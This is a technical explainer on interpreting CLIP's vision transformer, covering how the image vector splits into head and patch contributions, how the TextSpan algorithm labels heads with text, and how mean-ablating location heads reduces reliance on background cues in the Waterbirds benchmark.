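# Reading CLIP's attention heads and neurons in words, and removing the ones that carry misleading cues

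## What CLIP computes, and what a misleading cue does to it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) turns images and text into vectors (lists of numbers), so that an image and a caption that fits it get similar vectors. OpenAI released it in 2021, and engineers have since used it to classify images, outline objects in them and steer image generators. Because images and text share one vector space, researchers can also use words to describe what individual parts of the image network contribute to its output. They can then remove parts that carry misleading information, such as the scenery behind the object that the model should recognise.

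### Two encoders and one space

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each ends in a linear map into the joint space, which has 768 dimensions in the version that matters most here. The measure of closeness in this space is cosine similarity. For an image vector v and a text vector w,

sim(v, w) = ⟨v, w⟩ / (‖v‖ ‖w‖),

where ⟨v, w⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

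Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because people can describe the same photograph in many ways. They then chose the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption. Each batch held 32,768 real pairs among about 1.07 billion possible pairings. Training raised the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowered that of all the others, a method called contrastive training. This objective rewards the use of anything in an image that helps to pick out its caption, even if the caption is about something else.

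A trained CLIP can sort images into classes it wasn't trained to sort, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The image is then assigned to the class whose vector is most similar to its own. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, the best CLIP model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. The template "A photo of a …" alone added 1.3 points over the bare class name.

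Suppose the only two classes are "waterbird" and "landbird", and let a and b be their text vectors, both scaled to length 1. The model chooses "waterbird" exactly when ⟨v, a − b⟩ is positive, where v is the image vector. Anything that moves v along the direction a − b counts as evidence for a waterbird, whether it is a webbed foot or a stretch of sea.

### Inside the image encoder

OpenAI built CLIP's image encoders in two designs, and research on reading CLIP's parts in words has mostly dealt with one of them, the vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, which cuts an image into square patches and handles each patch as a language model handles a word. CLIP's ViT-L/14 ("L" for large, "14" for the width of a patch in pixels) takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. A linear map turns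 each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The resulting vectors are the image tokens. The network also uses a class token, which belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image. Only the class token's final state is mapped into the joint space.

The 257 tokens pass through 24 layers, each with an attention step followed by an MLP step (for "multilayer perceptron", a small feed-forward network). In the attention step, 16 attention heads work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a weight for each of the 257 tokens, and the weights add up to 1. The head then multiplies the token vectors by its own matrix, mixes them according to the weights and adds the mixture to the original token. Heads therefore move information between tokens, and the class token receives information from the patches only through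 the heads.

The MLP step works on each token separately. In the large model it has 4,096 neurons per layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the token's entries and passes it through a nonlinear function, and the layer adds a combination of the neurons' values back to the token. The whole encoder has 384 heads and 98,304 neurons. Layers and heads are usually numbered from zero, so L22H8 is head 8 of layer 22, and the last layer is layer 23.

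Each of these steps adds its result to what is already there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token and the outputs of all layers so far, and it does no processing itself. The paper also shows that the heads of one layer act independently and that their outputs add up. It studies small language models, but the vision transformer has the same structure. The final class token is therefore a sum with a term for each component, so CLIP's image vector can be split into the contributions of those components.

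A component adds its own term to the sum, which is its direct contribution to the result. It also changes the input to every later layer, and so changes what those layers add.

Most of the results on attention heads come from Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. They studied three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction of CLIP, pretrained on LAION-2B, a public collection of image-text pairs. Their ViT-L-14 has the same layout as OpenAI's but different training data and weights, so heads with the same number may have different roles in the two models.

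### Where misleading cues come from

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but does not determine it. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example: photos mostly show cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier can do well by telling grass from sand, but it will then fail on a cow in a desert.

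Contrastive training makes CLIP prone to such cues. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, analysed the training objective and found that the more often an object and a scene occur together, the more strongly training pulls the scene's image features towards the object's text vector. They write an image's score for a class as the sum of an object term, a background term, a term for the two in combination, and a remainder. The background term does not vanish when the picture contains no object, so an empty seascape can score well for "albatross".

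In an ordinary photograph the object and the background favour the same class, so the cue does no harm and may help with a small or blurred bird. When a familiar background appears behind the wrong object, the combination term is weak and the other two terms favour different classes. The model errs whenever the background favours the wrong class by more than the object favours the right one. This account is idealised, because it treats object and background as neatly separable, but it fits what Peng and colleagues found in photographs of people. The gap in CLIP's accuracy between women and men followed how often each appeared with the surrounding objects.

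### The Waterbirds test

To study this problem, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset whose backgrounds they chose, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They took bird photographs from the CUB collection and labelled seabirds and waterfowl (such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards) as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from another collection, Places. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

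Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. In the training set 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background. In the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water, so that there would be enough of the rare combinations to measure. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a paper on a different remedy for spurious cues, lists the sizes:

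| Group | Training | Validation | Test | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | 11.1% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | 11.1% |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 | 100% |

Zero-shot CLIP never trains on any of these images. If it mistakes a gull in a forest for a landbird, the association between forests and landbirds must come from the image-text pairs CLIP was trained on, not from the skew in the training column.

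The usual measure on this dataset is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. Average accuracy can be high even when a classifier fails on an entire group, because some groups are small. A classifier that gets all 642 test images of waterbirds on land wrong and every other test image right has an average accuracy of 88.9% (5,152 out of 5,794), but its worst-group accuracy is zero. A classifier that answers "landbird" for every image has an average accuracy of 77.8%.

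The gap can be even wider because Sagawa and colleagues average the groups' accuracies weighted by each group's share of the training set. Waterbirds on land then count for 56 out of 4,795, so failing on all of them lowers the average by only 1.2 points. A classifier that uses only the background would score 95.0% under this weighting and 50.0% on a plain count of test images. Average accuracies from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same weighting. Sagawa and colleagues also found a gap in a standard image network they trained on Waterbirds, which reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

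To separate the two sources of evidence, *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tests a classifier trained on Waterbirds with three versions of the same 1,000 test images: the usual input, the foreground alone, and the background alone. Given the background alone, the classifier was right on 90.6% and 97.3% of the images in the two groups where bird and background match, and on 30.3% and 34.5% in the two where they clash.

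When the classifier used only the foreground, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%. The matching groups lost about nine points each, and average accuracy barely changed, from 84.7% to 84.1%. Removing a spurious cue thus lowers accuracy on the images where the cue happened to be right. The separation of foreground from background was imperfect, since the masks came from the classifier's own choice of image segments and a blanked-out bird may leave its outline behind.

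Small differences in CLIP's worst-group accuracy on this test mean little, because with 642 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about two percentage points. The class names may also lower CLIP's scores. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, point out that "landbird" and "waterbird" are rare words on the web, and that CLIP's training data may have included too few examples for it to learn them well. They found that zero-shot CLIP often did worse than an ordinary network trained on the skewed data. Some of CLIP's errors on Waterbirds may therefore have nothing to do with backgrounds, and removing background information would not correct those errors. The dataset is still used, for example in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

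### Taking a part out

The most obvious way to remove a cue is to delete the entries of the image vector that carry it. Darbinyan and colleagues tried this on three image models other than CLIP, ranking entries by how much they depended on the bird rather than the background. For an older convolutional network, keeping only the 100 most bird-dependent entries raised a simple classifier's worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. For the vision transformer they tested, keeping the top entries made the results worse, most likely because each entry mixed bird and background. If the same is true of CLIP, single entries of its final vector are the wrong units to remove, and it makes sense to try removing the components that write to the vector instead.

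The standard tool for this is mean ablation. Let c(I) be what a component contributes for image I. Mean ablation replaces c(I), for every image, with the average of c over a set of K images:

c̄ = (c(I₁) + … + c(I_K)) / K.

The component now adds the same thing for every image, so it no longer carries information about any particular one. For example, a hypothetical head might add 0.04 to the "waterbird" score when the background is water and nothing when it is land. Its average over equal numbers of both is 0.02, so after ablation it adds 0.02 for every image. Setting the contribution to zero would also remove the difference, but it would lower the "waterbird" score by 0.02 on average and could needlessly tip close decisions towards "landbird".

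Gandelsman and colleagues ablate only a head's direct contribution to the image vector. Later layers still receive the head's original output, so its effects through those layers remain in the image vector. Mean ablation also removes anything useful the head contributed, along with the cue.

In the full procedure, researchers split the image vector into the contributions of its components, label each component with the texts that best describe its output, and check the labels. They then remove the components whose labels name the spurious cue, and test whether accuracy has improved on the groups of images where the cue had misled the model. Gandelsman and colleagues raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L-14 on Waterbirds from 47.7%, slightly below chance, to 72.9% by removing heads they had labelled as representing locations.

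## Splitting the image vector into heads, layers and patches

For a given image, CLIP's image vector can be split exactly and without extra training, because the residual stream makes the final class token a sum. Gandelsman and colleagues split the vector down to single heads and single patches.

### From the last layer back to the first

Let z(i, l) be the state of token i after layer l. Token 0 is the class token, tokens 1 to N are the image patches, and l = 0 is the state before the first layer. Let A(l) be what the attention step of layer l adds to the class token, and M(l) what the MLP step adds. One layer then does the following:

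z(0, l) = z(0, l − 1) + A(l) + M(l).

The same equation holds one layer earlier, for z(0, l − 1). Substituting it, and repeating this down to the first layer, gives

z(0, L) = z(0, 0) + A(1) + … + A(L) + M(1) + … + M(L),

where L is the number of layers. CLIP multiplies the final class token by a learned matrix P, which in ViT-L-14 turns 1,024 numbers into the 768 of the joint space. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the image vector v is

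v = P z(0, 0) + Σₗ P A(l) + Σₗ P M(l).

With 24 layers, this makes 49 vectors in the joint space: one from the class token's starting value, 24 from the attention steps and 24 from the MLP steps.

The attention terms split further, because the heads of a layer work independently and each head's output is a weighted sum over tokens:

A(l) = Σₕ Σᵢ α(i, l, h) W(l, h) z(i, l − 1).

Here h runs over the H heads of the layer and i over all N + 1 tokens. The term α(i, l, h) is the attention weight that head h of layer l gives token i when it updates the class token. W(l, h) is the head's matrix, which is 1,024 × 1,024 in ViT-L-14. It is the product of two narrower matrices with a shared dimension of 64 (1,024 divided by 16 heads), so a head's output can vary in at most 64 dimensions of the joint space.

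Applying P to a single term gives the smallest piece of the split,

c(i, l, h) = α(i, l, h) P W(l, h) z(i, l − 1),

which is the direct contribution of token i through head h of layer l. With 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 tokens, ViT-L-14 has 98,688 such pieces for every image. Adding them up over the tokens leaves one vector per head:

head(l, h) = Σᵢ c(i, l, h).

These 384 vectors are what researchers label and remove. (The formulas count layers and heads from 1, while names such as L22H8 count from zero.)

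The score that decides between two classes splits in the same way. If a and b are the text vectors for "waterbird" and "landbird", the model chooses "waterbird" when ⟨v, a − b⟩ is positive and "landbird" when it is negative. This score is the sum of ⟨head(l, h), a − b⟩ over all heads, plus the corresponding terms for the MLP steps and the starting class token. Each head therefore adds a positive or negative amount to the score for each image. A head that carries information about scenery could add a large amount without providing any information about the bird.

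The derivation depends on the architecture. OpenAI's other CLIP design, the ResNet, is a convolutional network with a single attention layer at its end. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) applies the same sum over heads and tokens to that layer. It then splits each head's output by neuron, because the layer has few heads and each encodes several concepts.

### Layer normalization and the length of the vector

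The formulas above leave out layer normalization, which rescales the entries of a token. In many versions of CLIP, it comes between the last layer and the matrix P. For a token x it computes

LN(x) = γ ∗ (x − μ) / s + β, with s = √(σ² + ε).

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's entries, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, γ and β are learned vectors, and ∗ multiplies entry by entry. Because s depends on the whole token, the function isn't linear and generally can't be applied to each term separately.

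The remedy is to run the image through the network first. After that, μ and s are plain numbers for this image, and the formula rearranges to

LN(x) = (γ / s) ∗ x − (μγ / s − β).

Gandelsman and colleagues record μ and s during the run and absorb the factor γ / s into P. They divide the remaining shift equally among all the pieces c(i, l, h), so each head of ViT-L-14 receives 1/384 of it. With these corrections, the terms again add up exactly to v.

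The equal division is a convention, since nothing in the network assigns the shift to particular heads. Only β is the same for every image, because μ and s change from image to image, although Peng and colleagues describe the whole shift as constant. μ and s also keep their recorded values when someone later replaces one of the terms, so mean ablation of a direct contribution doesn't show how the normalization would have changed in response.

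Layer normalization also precedes every attention and MLP step. The formula for each piece therefore uses the normalized token instead of z(i, l − 1), but the sum over layers doesn't change, because it uses only each step's output. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which analyses heads from their weights without running any images, folds γ and β into the head's matrices and centres by subtracting means there. It omits the division by s, which changes a vector's length but not its direction. This is enough to find the directions a head writes to, but measuring how much a head contributed for a given photograph requires the actual value of s.

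Cosine similarity also divides by the length ‖v‖ of the image vector. This length depends on the whole vector, but it is the same positive number for every class. Suppose two class texts, both scaled to length 1, have inner products of 6 and 5 with an image vector of length 20. Their similarities are 0.30 and 0.25. If the image vector had length 10 and the same inner products, the similarities would be 0.60 and 0.50, and the same class would win. To explain which class wins, one can therefore ignore ‖v‖ and work with the inner products, which split into a sum. The length does matter when comparing scores between images.

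### Which layers contribute directly

Most of the 49 vectors have little effect on the result. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this by mean ablation on ImageNet in three OpenCLIP models. They replaced the direct contributions of all MLP steps at once with their averages over the validation images, then measured zero-shot accuracy again. In another test, they did the same to the pieces with i = 0, in which the class token receives information from its own earlier state rather than from a patch.

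| Model | Intact | MLP steps averaged out | Class token's own pieces averaged out | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

Averaging out the MLP contributions lowered accuracy by between one and three points. In ViT-L-14, where 24 of the 49 vectors come from MLP steps, it fell by 1.1 points.

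Peng and colleagues repeated the MLP test on four OpenCLIP models, using averages over batches of images, and found a similar drop for ViT-L/14, from 74.01% to 73.22%. When they instead averaged out all the attention contributions, accuracy fell to 0.05%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The MLP contributions therefore don't seem to hold a usable copy of the information that the heads supply.

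Only the last few attention layers have much direct effect on CLIP's accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of the first attention layer with their average across images, then did the same for the first two layers, and so on. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, when it fell sharply. In ViT-L-14 these are layers 20 to 23, which hold 64 of the 384 heads. The search for heads that carry a misleading cue can start with these 64.

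Mean ablation measures how much a contribution varies from image to image in ways that affect the answer, not how large the contribution is. A long vector that is the same for every image would therefore count as unimportant. The choice of ImageNet also matters, because its labels name objects. A component that contributes information about places or written words could matter more in another task.

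### Direct and indirect effects

The MLP steps and early layers can still be useful despite the results of these tests, because later heads build on their output. The formula for c(i, l, h) contains z(i, l − 1), the state of a token after all earlier layers, which includes everything that the earlier attention and MLP steps added to the token. Suppose an MLP step in layer 15 turns a pattern of edges into something like "feather" at one patch, and a head in layer 22 moves that result to the class token. The split counts the whole contribution under the head and none of it under the MLP step's direct term.

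A component's indirect effect is the effect it has by changing the input to later layers. Only the last MLP step has no indirect effect, because no layer follows it. A head in the last layer can act indirectly through that MLP step, and a head in layer 20 can also act through everything in layers 21 to 23.

In a follow-up, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) showed how much the MLP layers matter. They used OpenAI's ViT-B-32, a smaller model with 12 layers. When they averaged out what the neurons of layer 9 contribute through later attention heads, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. Peng and colleagues measured 65.63% for an intact OpenCLIP model of the same size. A single MLP layer can therefore account for a large part of the model's accuracy, even though the direct contributions of MLP layers are nearly constant. In ViT-L-14,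 the largest drop from one layer was smaller, and the effect was spread over more layers.

Gandelsman and colleagues also replaced the activations of the same layer's neurons with their averages and let the change affect the rest of the network. Accuracy then fell less, to 52.3%, which they attribute to other components compensating for part of the loss. The result of an ablation depends on which paths the researcher cuts. The split into heads covers only the direct path, which Gandelsman and colleagues name as a limitation of their 2023 work. A head's vector shows what reaches the output through that head, regardless of which earlier components produced it.

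### The split by patches

Adding up the pieces over layers and heads instead of tokens gives one vector per position in the image:

patch(i) = Σₗ Σₕ c(i, l, h).

For a text with vector w, the inner product ⟨patch(i), w⟩ is the amount that position i adds to the image's score for that text. ViT-L-14 has 256 patches, so these amounts form a 16 by 16 grid that can be drawn over the photograph as a heatmap. Subtracting one text's heatmap from another's shows which regions favour which description, as Gandelsman and colleagues illustrate on their project page. On a Waterbirds image, the difference between the heatmaps for "waterbird" and "landbird" would show how much of the evidence came from the patches covering the bird and how much from the scenery.

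These maps require careful interpretation because a late token no longer describes only its own patch. By layer 20, attention has mixed information among all the positions many times. A heatmap shows which tokens the class token collected its information from, but that information may have first entered the network elsewhere. Experiments are needed to check whether the two places match.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the heatmaps on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs in which people outlined the main object. They made a heatmap for the correct class name, subtracted the average heatmap over all ImageNet classes to remove a general bias, and applied a threshold to the result to get an outline. The main measure was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area the predicted and true regions share by the area they cover together. Two regions of equal size that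 share 70% of their area score about 54%.

The patch split scored 54.50%. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 47.47% when applied to CLIP. That method, from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, uses gradients to trace relevance back through the network. The patch split also led on the two other measures, including pixel accuracy, where it got 75.21% of pixels correct and the next best method got 70.27%. It was never trained on outlines, so the late tokens must keep a good deal of information about their own location.

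Later work has improved on this result. In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues obtained slightly better outlines from the activations of CLIP's neurons. In *ConceptAttention* (2025), Helbling, Meral and colleagues obtained much better ones from Flux, a model that generates images from text. *RefAM* (2025) reports a slightly higher score with the same model.

| Method | Network | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance with gradients, Chefer and colleagues | Ordinary image classifier | 61.95% |
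| The same method, run by Gandelsman and colleagues in 2023 | CLIP | 47.47% |
| Patch split, 2023 | CLIP | 54.50% |
| Patch split, rerun by Gandelsman and colleagues in 2024 | CLIP | 58.1% |
| Neuron activations, 2024 | CLIP | 59.0% |
| Helbling and colleagues | Flux | 71.04% |
| *RefAM* | Flux | 71.37% |

The comparison tables in both 2025 papers list the score of 61.95% under CLIP, next to the patch split's 54.50%. Chefer and colleagues reported the same 61.95% for an ordinary classifier, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method works better on CLIP.

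Photographs with several kinds of object are harder. When Helbling and colleagues labeled each patch of such images with its highest-scoring concept, the patch split reached an mIoU of 38.10%, compared with 51.39% for their own method. Gandelsman and colleagues noticed that the patch heatmaps tend to mark the most distinctive parts of an object and miss the rest.

A segmentation score is an imperfect test of whether a heatmap can reveal misleading cues, though, because it measures how well the heatmap covers the object. If CLIP recognises an albatross partly by the sea behind it, an accurate map of the evidence should include the sea, which would lower its score. Chefer and colleagues also used a test better suited to this purpose. They blanked out pixels in order of their supposed relevance and measured how fast the classifier's accuracy fell.

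Peng and colleagues use the patch split to counter background cues. They treat the MLP and class-token terms as constants, as the ablation results allow, and score each patch vector against all the class texts. A patch that resembles none of the classes counts as background. They then estimate what CLIP would produce for the background alone by taking a weighted average of the patch vectors, and subtract the class probabilities for this estimate from those for the full image. Because this method removes the background by its position in the picture, it depends on telling background patches from object patches in every image, whereas removing a head applies the same change to all images.

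The two splits can also be combined. Keeping one head's pieces c(i, l, h) separate gives a heatmap of where in the picture that head's output comes from. In one example from Gandelsman and colleagues, their labelling algorithm, TextSpan, had chosen a set of texts for head L22H13. The text that best matched the head's output for the image was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contributed most to the match were those showing the Eiffel Tower.

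## Labelling a head with text

One image isn't enough to identify a head's role. The match between L22H13 and Paris could mean that the head carries information about places, towers or metalwork. Photographs of other cities and towers would separate these possibilities, so Gandelsman and colleagues compare a head's outputs over many images. For each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L-14, TextSpan searches a list of candidate texts for the few that account for most of the differences between that head's outputs.

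### The procedure

Let c₁, …, c_K be the outputs of one head for K images, and c̄ their average. The variance that a set of texts T explains is

V(T) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖Proj_T(cₖ − c̄)‖²,

where Proj_T(x) is the part of x that a weighted sum of the texts' vectors can reproduce. If the texts can reproduce every difference between the outputs, V(T) equals the total variance of the outputs. If all the differences are at right angles to the texts, V(T) is zero.

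The formula subtracts c̄, so anything the head adds equally to every image does not affect the labels. The labels describe only the part of the output that mean ablation would remove.

The goal is to find the m texts with the highest V(T). Trying every combination is impossible, since a list of 3,498 texts contains more than 10¹³⁰ different sets of 60. TextSpan is a greedy algorithm, which means that it takes the best-scoring text in each round and never revises an earlier choice:

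1. Run K images through the network and record the head's output for each.
2. Encode the candidate texts and project each text's vector onto the span of the outputs, that is, onto the space of all their weighted sums.
3. For each text, compute the inner product with every output, and take the variance of these K numbers.
4. Add the text with the largest variance to the list. Call its projected vector r.
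5. Remove the direction of r from every output and every text, by replacing each vector x with x − (⟨x, r⟩ / ‖r‖²) r.
6. Return to step 3 until the list contains m texts.

Step 2 ensures that the direction TextSpan removes in step 5 lies inside the space of the head's outputs. It doesn't change the inner products in the first round, because the part of a text that it discards is at right angles to all the outputs.

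Variance doesn't depend on sign, so a text can become a head's label because some images move the head's output strongly away from that text. The label therefore describes an axis along which the output varies, and an image can lie at either end.

### A worked example

Suppose the joint space had only two dimensions, and a head's outputs for four images were (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1). Their average is (0, 0), so the variance of a text's inner products is simply the mean of their squares. The list has three invented texts, all of length 1:

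| Text | Vector | Inner products with the four outputs | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sea" | (1, 0) | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 9 |
| "red" | (0, 1) | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 |
| "red sunset at sea" | (0.8, 0.6) | 3, −1.8, 1.8, −3 | 6.12 |

TextSpan picks "sea" and removes the horizontal direction from the outputs and the text vectors. The outputs become (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1). The vector for "red" stays at (0, 1), and "red sunset at sea" shrinks to (0, 0.6). In the second round "red" scores 1 and "red sunset at sea" scores 0.36, so TextSpan picks "red". The sunset text came second in the first round mostly because of the direction it shares with "sea". The total variance of the original outputs is 10, of which "sea" explains 9 and "red" the remaining 1.

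TextSpan doesn't rescale the texts to length 1 between rounds. After the first round, "red" and "red sunset at sea" point in the same direction, so either would explain all the remaining variance. In this example, not rescaling only breaks the tie. TextSpan picks "red" because it overlaps less with the text already on the list and so has more of its length left.

In three dimensions, the same rule can lead to a worse choice. Suppose the outputs vary independently along three axes, with variances of 9, 4 and 1, and the texts are (1, 0, 0), (0.917, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0, 1). TextSpan picks (1, 0, 0) first and removes that direction from the other two, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first of these scores 0.4² × 4 = 0.64 and the second scores 1, so TextSpan picks (0, 0, 1). This explains a variance of 1, although the other text would have explained 4.

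Dividing each score by the squared length of the text's remaining vector would correct this. But it would also favour texts that have almost none of their vector left, and that small remainder may have little to do with what the text means. The current rule explains somewhat less variance, but the words it lists are more likely to fit the directions they stand for.

### Comparison with principal component analysis

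Principal component analysis (PCA) solves the same problem without requiring the directions to be texts. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. Standard linear algebra gives the exact solution. In the worked example, PCA would find (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both happen to be texts, but a principal component usually lies between texts and has no name. For a given number of directions, no set of texts can explain more variance than the principal components. TextSpan's directions may therefore explain less variance, but people can read them.

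Hupert, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Describing Sets of Images with Textual-PCA*, had similarly replaced the principal components of image vectors with phrases to describe collections of photographs, after finding that the components lacked semantic meaning. A captioning model, BLIP, generated the phrases, and each one had to match some images much better than others and differ from the earlier phrases. For a collection of bridge photographs, the phrases showed that the pictures differed mainly in the type of bridge and in whether it crossed a river. TextSpan instead chooses phrases from a fixed list and uses them to describe the output of one head.

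TextSpan's labels depend more on the first principal component in some heads than in others. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) examined the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L, using the candidate texts of Gandelsman and colleagues. They used TextSpan to select five texts for each head's whole output, and a related algorithm to select five for the first principal component alone. The two lists were nearly the same for L22H8, a head whose texts are about letters of the alphabet. Their similarity was almost five standard deviations above the average similarity between TextSpan's selections and the whole list of candidates. For L20H8, the lists differed substantially. Basile and colleagues conclude that one direction captures nearly all of the role of some heads, while the role of others is spread over several directions.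 In the late layers of the large vision transformers they measured, the first component explained only about 10% of a head's variance on average.

The same paper proves that TextSpan is almost identical to Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit, a signal-processing algorithm from 2006. Unlike that algorithm, TextSpan projects the texts at the start and scores them by variance instead of by the sum of absolute inner products. The proof also shows that shortening the texts in step 5 doesn't change the next round's scores, because the same direction has already been removed from the outputs. In the worked example, the original vector (0.8, 0.6) and the shortened vector (0, 0.6) both have an inner product of 0.6 with the output (0, 1).

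The later paper *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) applied the older algorithm to a language model, Mistral-7B, using the vectors of the model's own output tokens (words and pieces of words) in place of sentences. The resulting labels were also readable. For quiz questions, one head's top five tokens were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February", and another's were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English".

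A simpler method is to take the best tokens for each question separately and count which come up most often. For the second head, this returned "American", "Americans", "California", "America" and a second "American" token. Near-synonyms can fill the list because this method has no step that removes directions already covered.

### The description pool

TextSpan can only return texts from its pool of candidate descriptions. Gandelsman and colleagues used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to write theirs. They asked for short, generic descriptions that each covered one image characteristic and together covered as many kinds of image as possible, and they gave examples such as "Warm indoor scene" and "An image with cold green tones". They then looked for patterns in the first results and manually prompted ChatGPT for more sentences of the same kind, including more colours and letters. The final pool has 3,498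 sentences.

A head's list of texts can look uniform partly because many similar sentences were added to the pool. If the pool had only one sentence about a letter, a head that carries information about letters would list that sentence above texts about other things. With sentences for many letters, its top five texts can all be about letters. A head for a property that nobody thought to add may therefore look less coherent than it is.

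Some sentences in the pool are also garbled. The top text for L20H3 is "Intrica wood carvingte", presumably a scrambled "Intricate wood carving". TextSpan uses only the vector that CLIP's text encoder assigns to a sentence, so it can select a sentence that makes no sense to a reader.

### How much of the image vector the texts preserve

Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether the texts capture what matters in the heads' outputs by rebuilding the image vector from the texts. In ViT-L-14, they replaced the output of each of the 64 late heads with its projection onto that head's texts, and replaced all the other terms, from the MLP steps and the earlier attention layers, with their averages. With 60 texts per head, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. The texts caused only part of this 2.5-point loss, because averaging out the MLP steps alone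 lowers accuracy by about one point.

Gandelsman and colleagues describe the result as reducing each head's 768-dimensional vector to a 60-dimensional space, but a head's output can vary in at most 64 dimensions. Sixty independent texts, once projected into that 64-dimensional space, leave out only a few dimensions, and because the texts are chosen greedily, those dimensions probably contain little of the variation. High accuracy with 60 texts is therefore weak evidence that the texts are well chosen, and using fewer texts is a harder test.

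Gandelsman and colleagues repeated the test with 10 to 60 texts per head and with other pools of the same size. One pool held the 3,498 most common English words in a large collection of web text from Google, and another held 3,498 random vectors that corresponded to no text. The ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than either pool at every number of texts tested. Since the algorithm and the number of candidates were the same, the advantage must come from the directions of the sentences' vectors, which fit the heads' variation better than those of single words or random vectors.

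A larger pool of sentences gave even higher accuracy when each head had few texts. For this pool, ChatGPT listed 40 characteristics of each ImageNet class, which gave 28,767 different sentences, about eight times as many as the smaller pool. With 60 texts per head, the two pools reached similar accuracy. The larger pool also had an advantage apart from its size, because its sentences described the classes used in the test.

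Accuracy measures whether the chosen directions preserve the information needed to tell ImageNet classes apart, not whether the words describe a head's role correctly. A garbled sentence can contribute as much to accuracy as a clear one.

### The roles in ViT-L-14

TextSpan produces a list of texts for each head but does not name the head's role, as *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) points out. Gandelsman and colleagues read the lists and named the roles themselves. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) used ChatGPT to name them, with five hand-labelled heads as examples.

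For some heads the role is obvious from the top texts:

| Head | Role | Some of the top five texts |
|---|---|---|
| L21H11 | Geolocation | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
| L22H2 | Kinds of place | "Urban park greenery", "Urban subway station", "Tranquil boating on a lake" |
| L22H11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
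| L23H10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3", "The number fifteen" |
| L22H8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", and the same for F, D, T and X |
| L22H1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "A sphere" |
| L23H12 | Texture | "Image with polka dot patterns", "Striped design", "Checkered design" |

The paper gives two different lists for L23H12. The table uses the list from the appendix, which covers all 64 heads. The shorter list in the main text includes pointillism, woven baskets and houndstooth, but the appendix lists those texts under L22H0. Both lists for L23H12 are mostly patterns and textures, so the head's role is the same either way.

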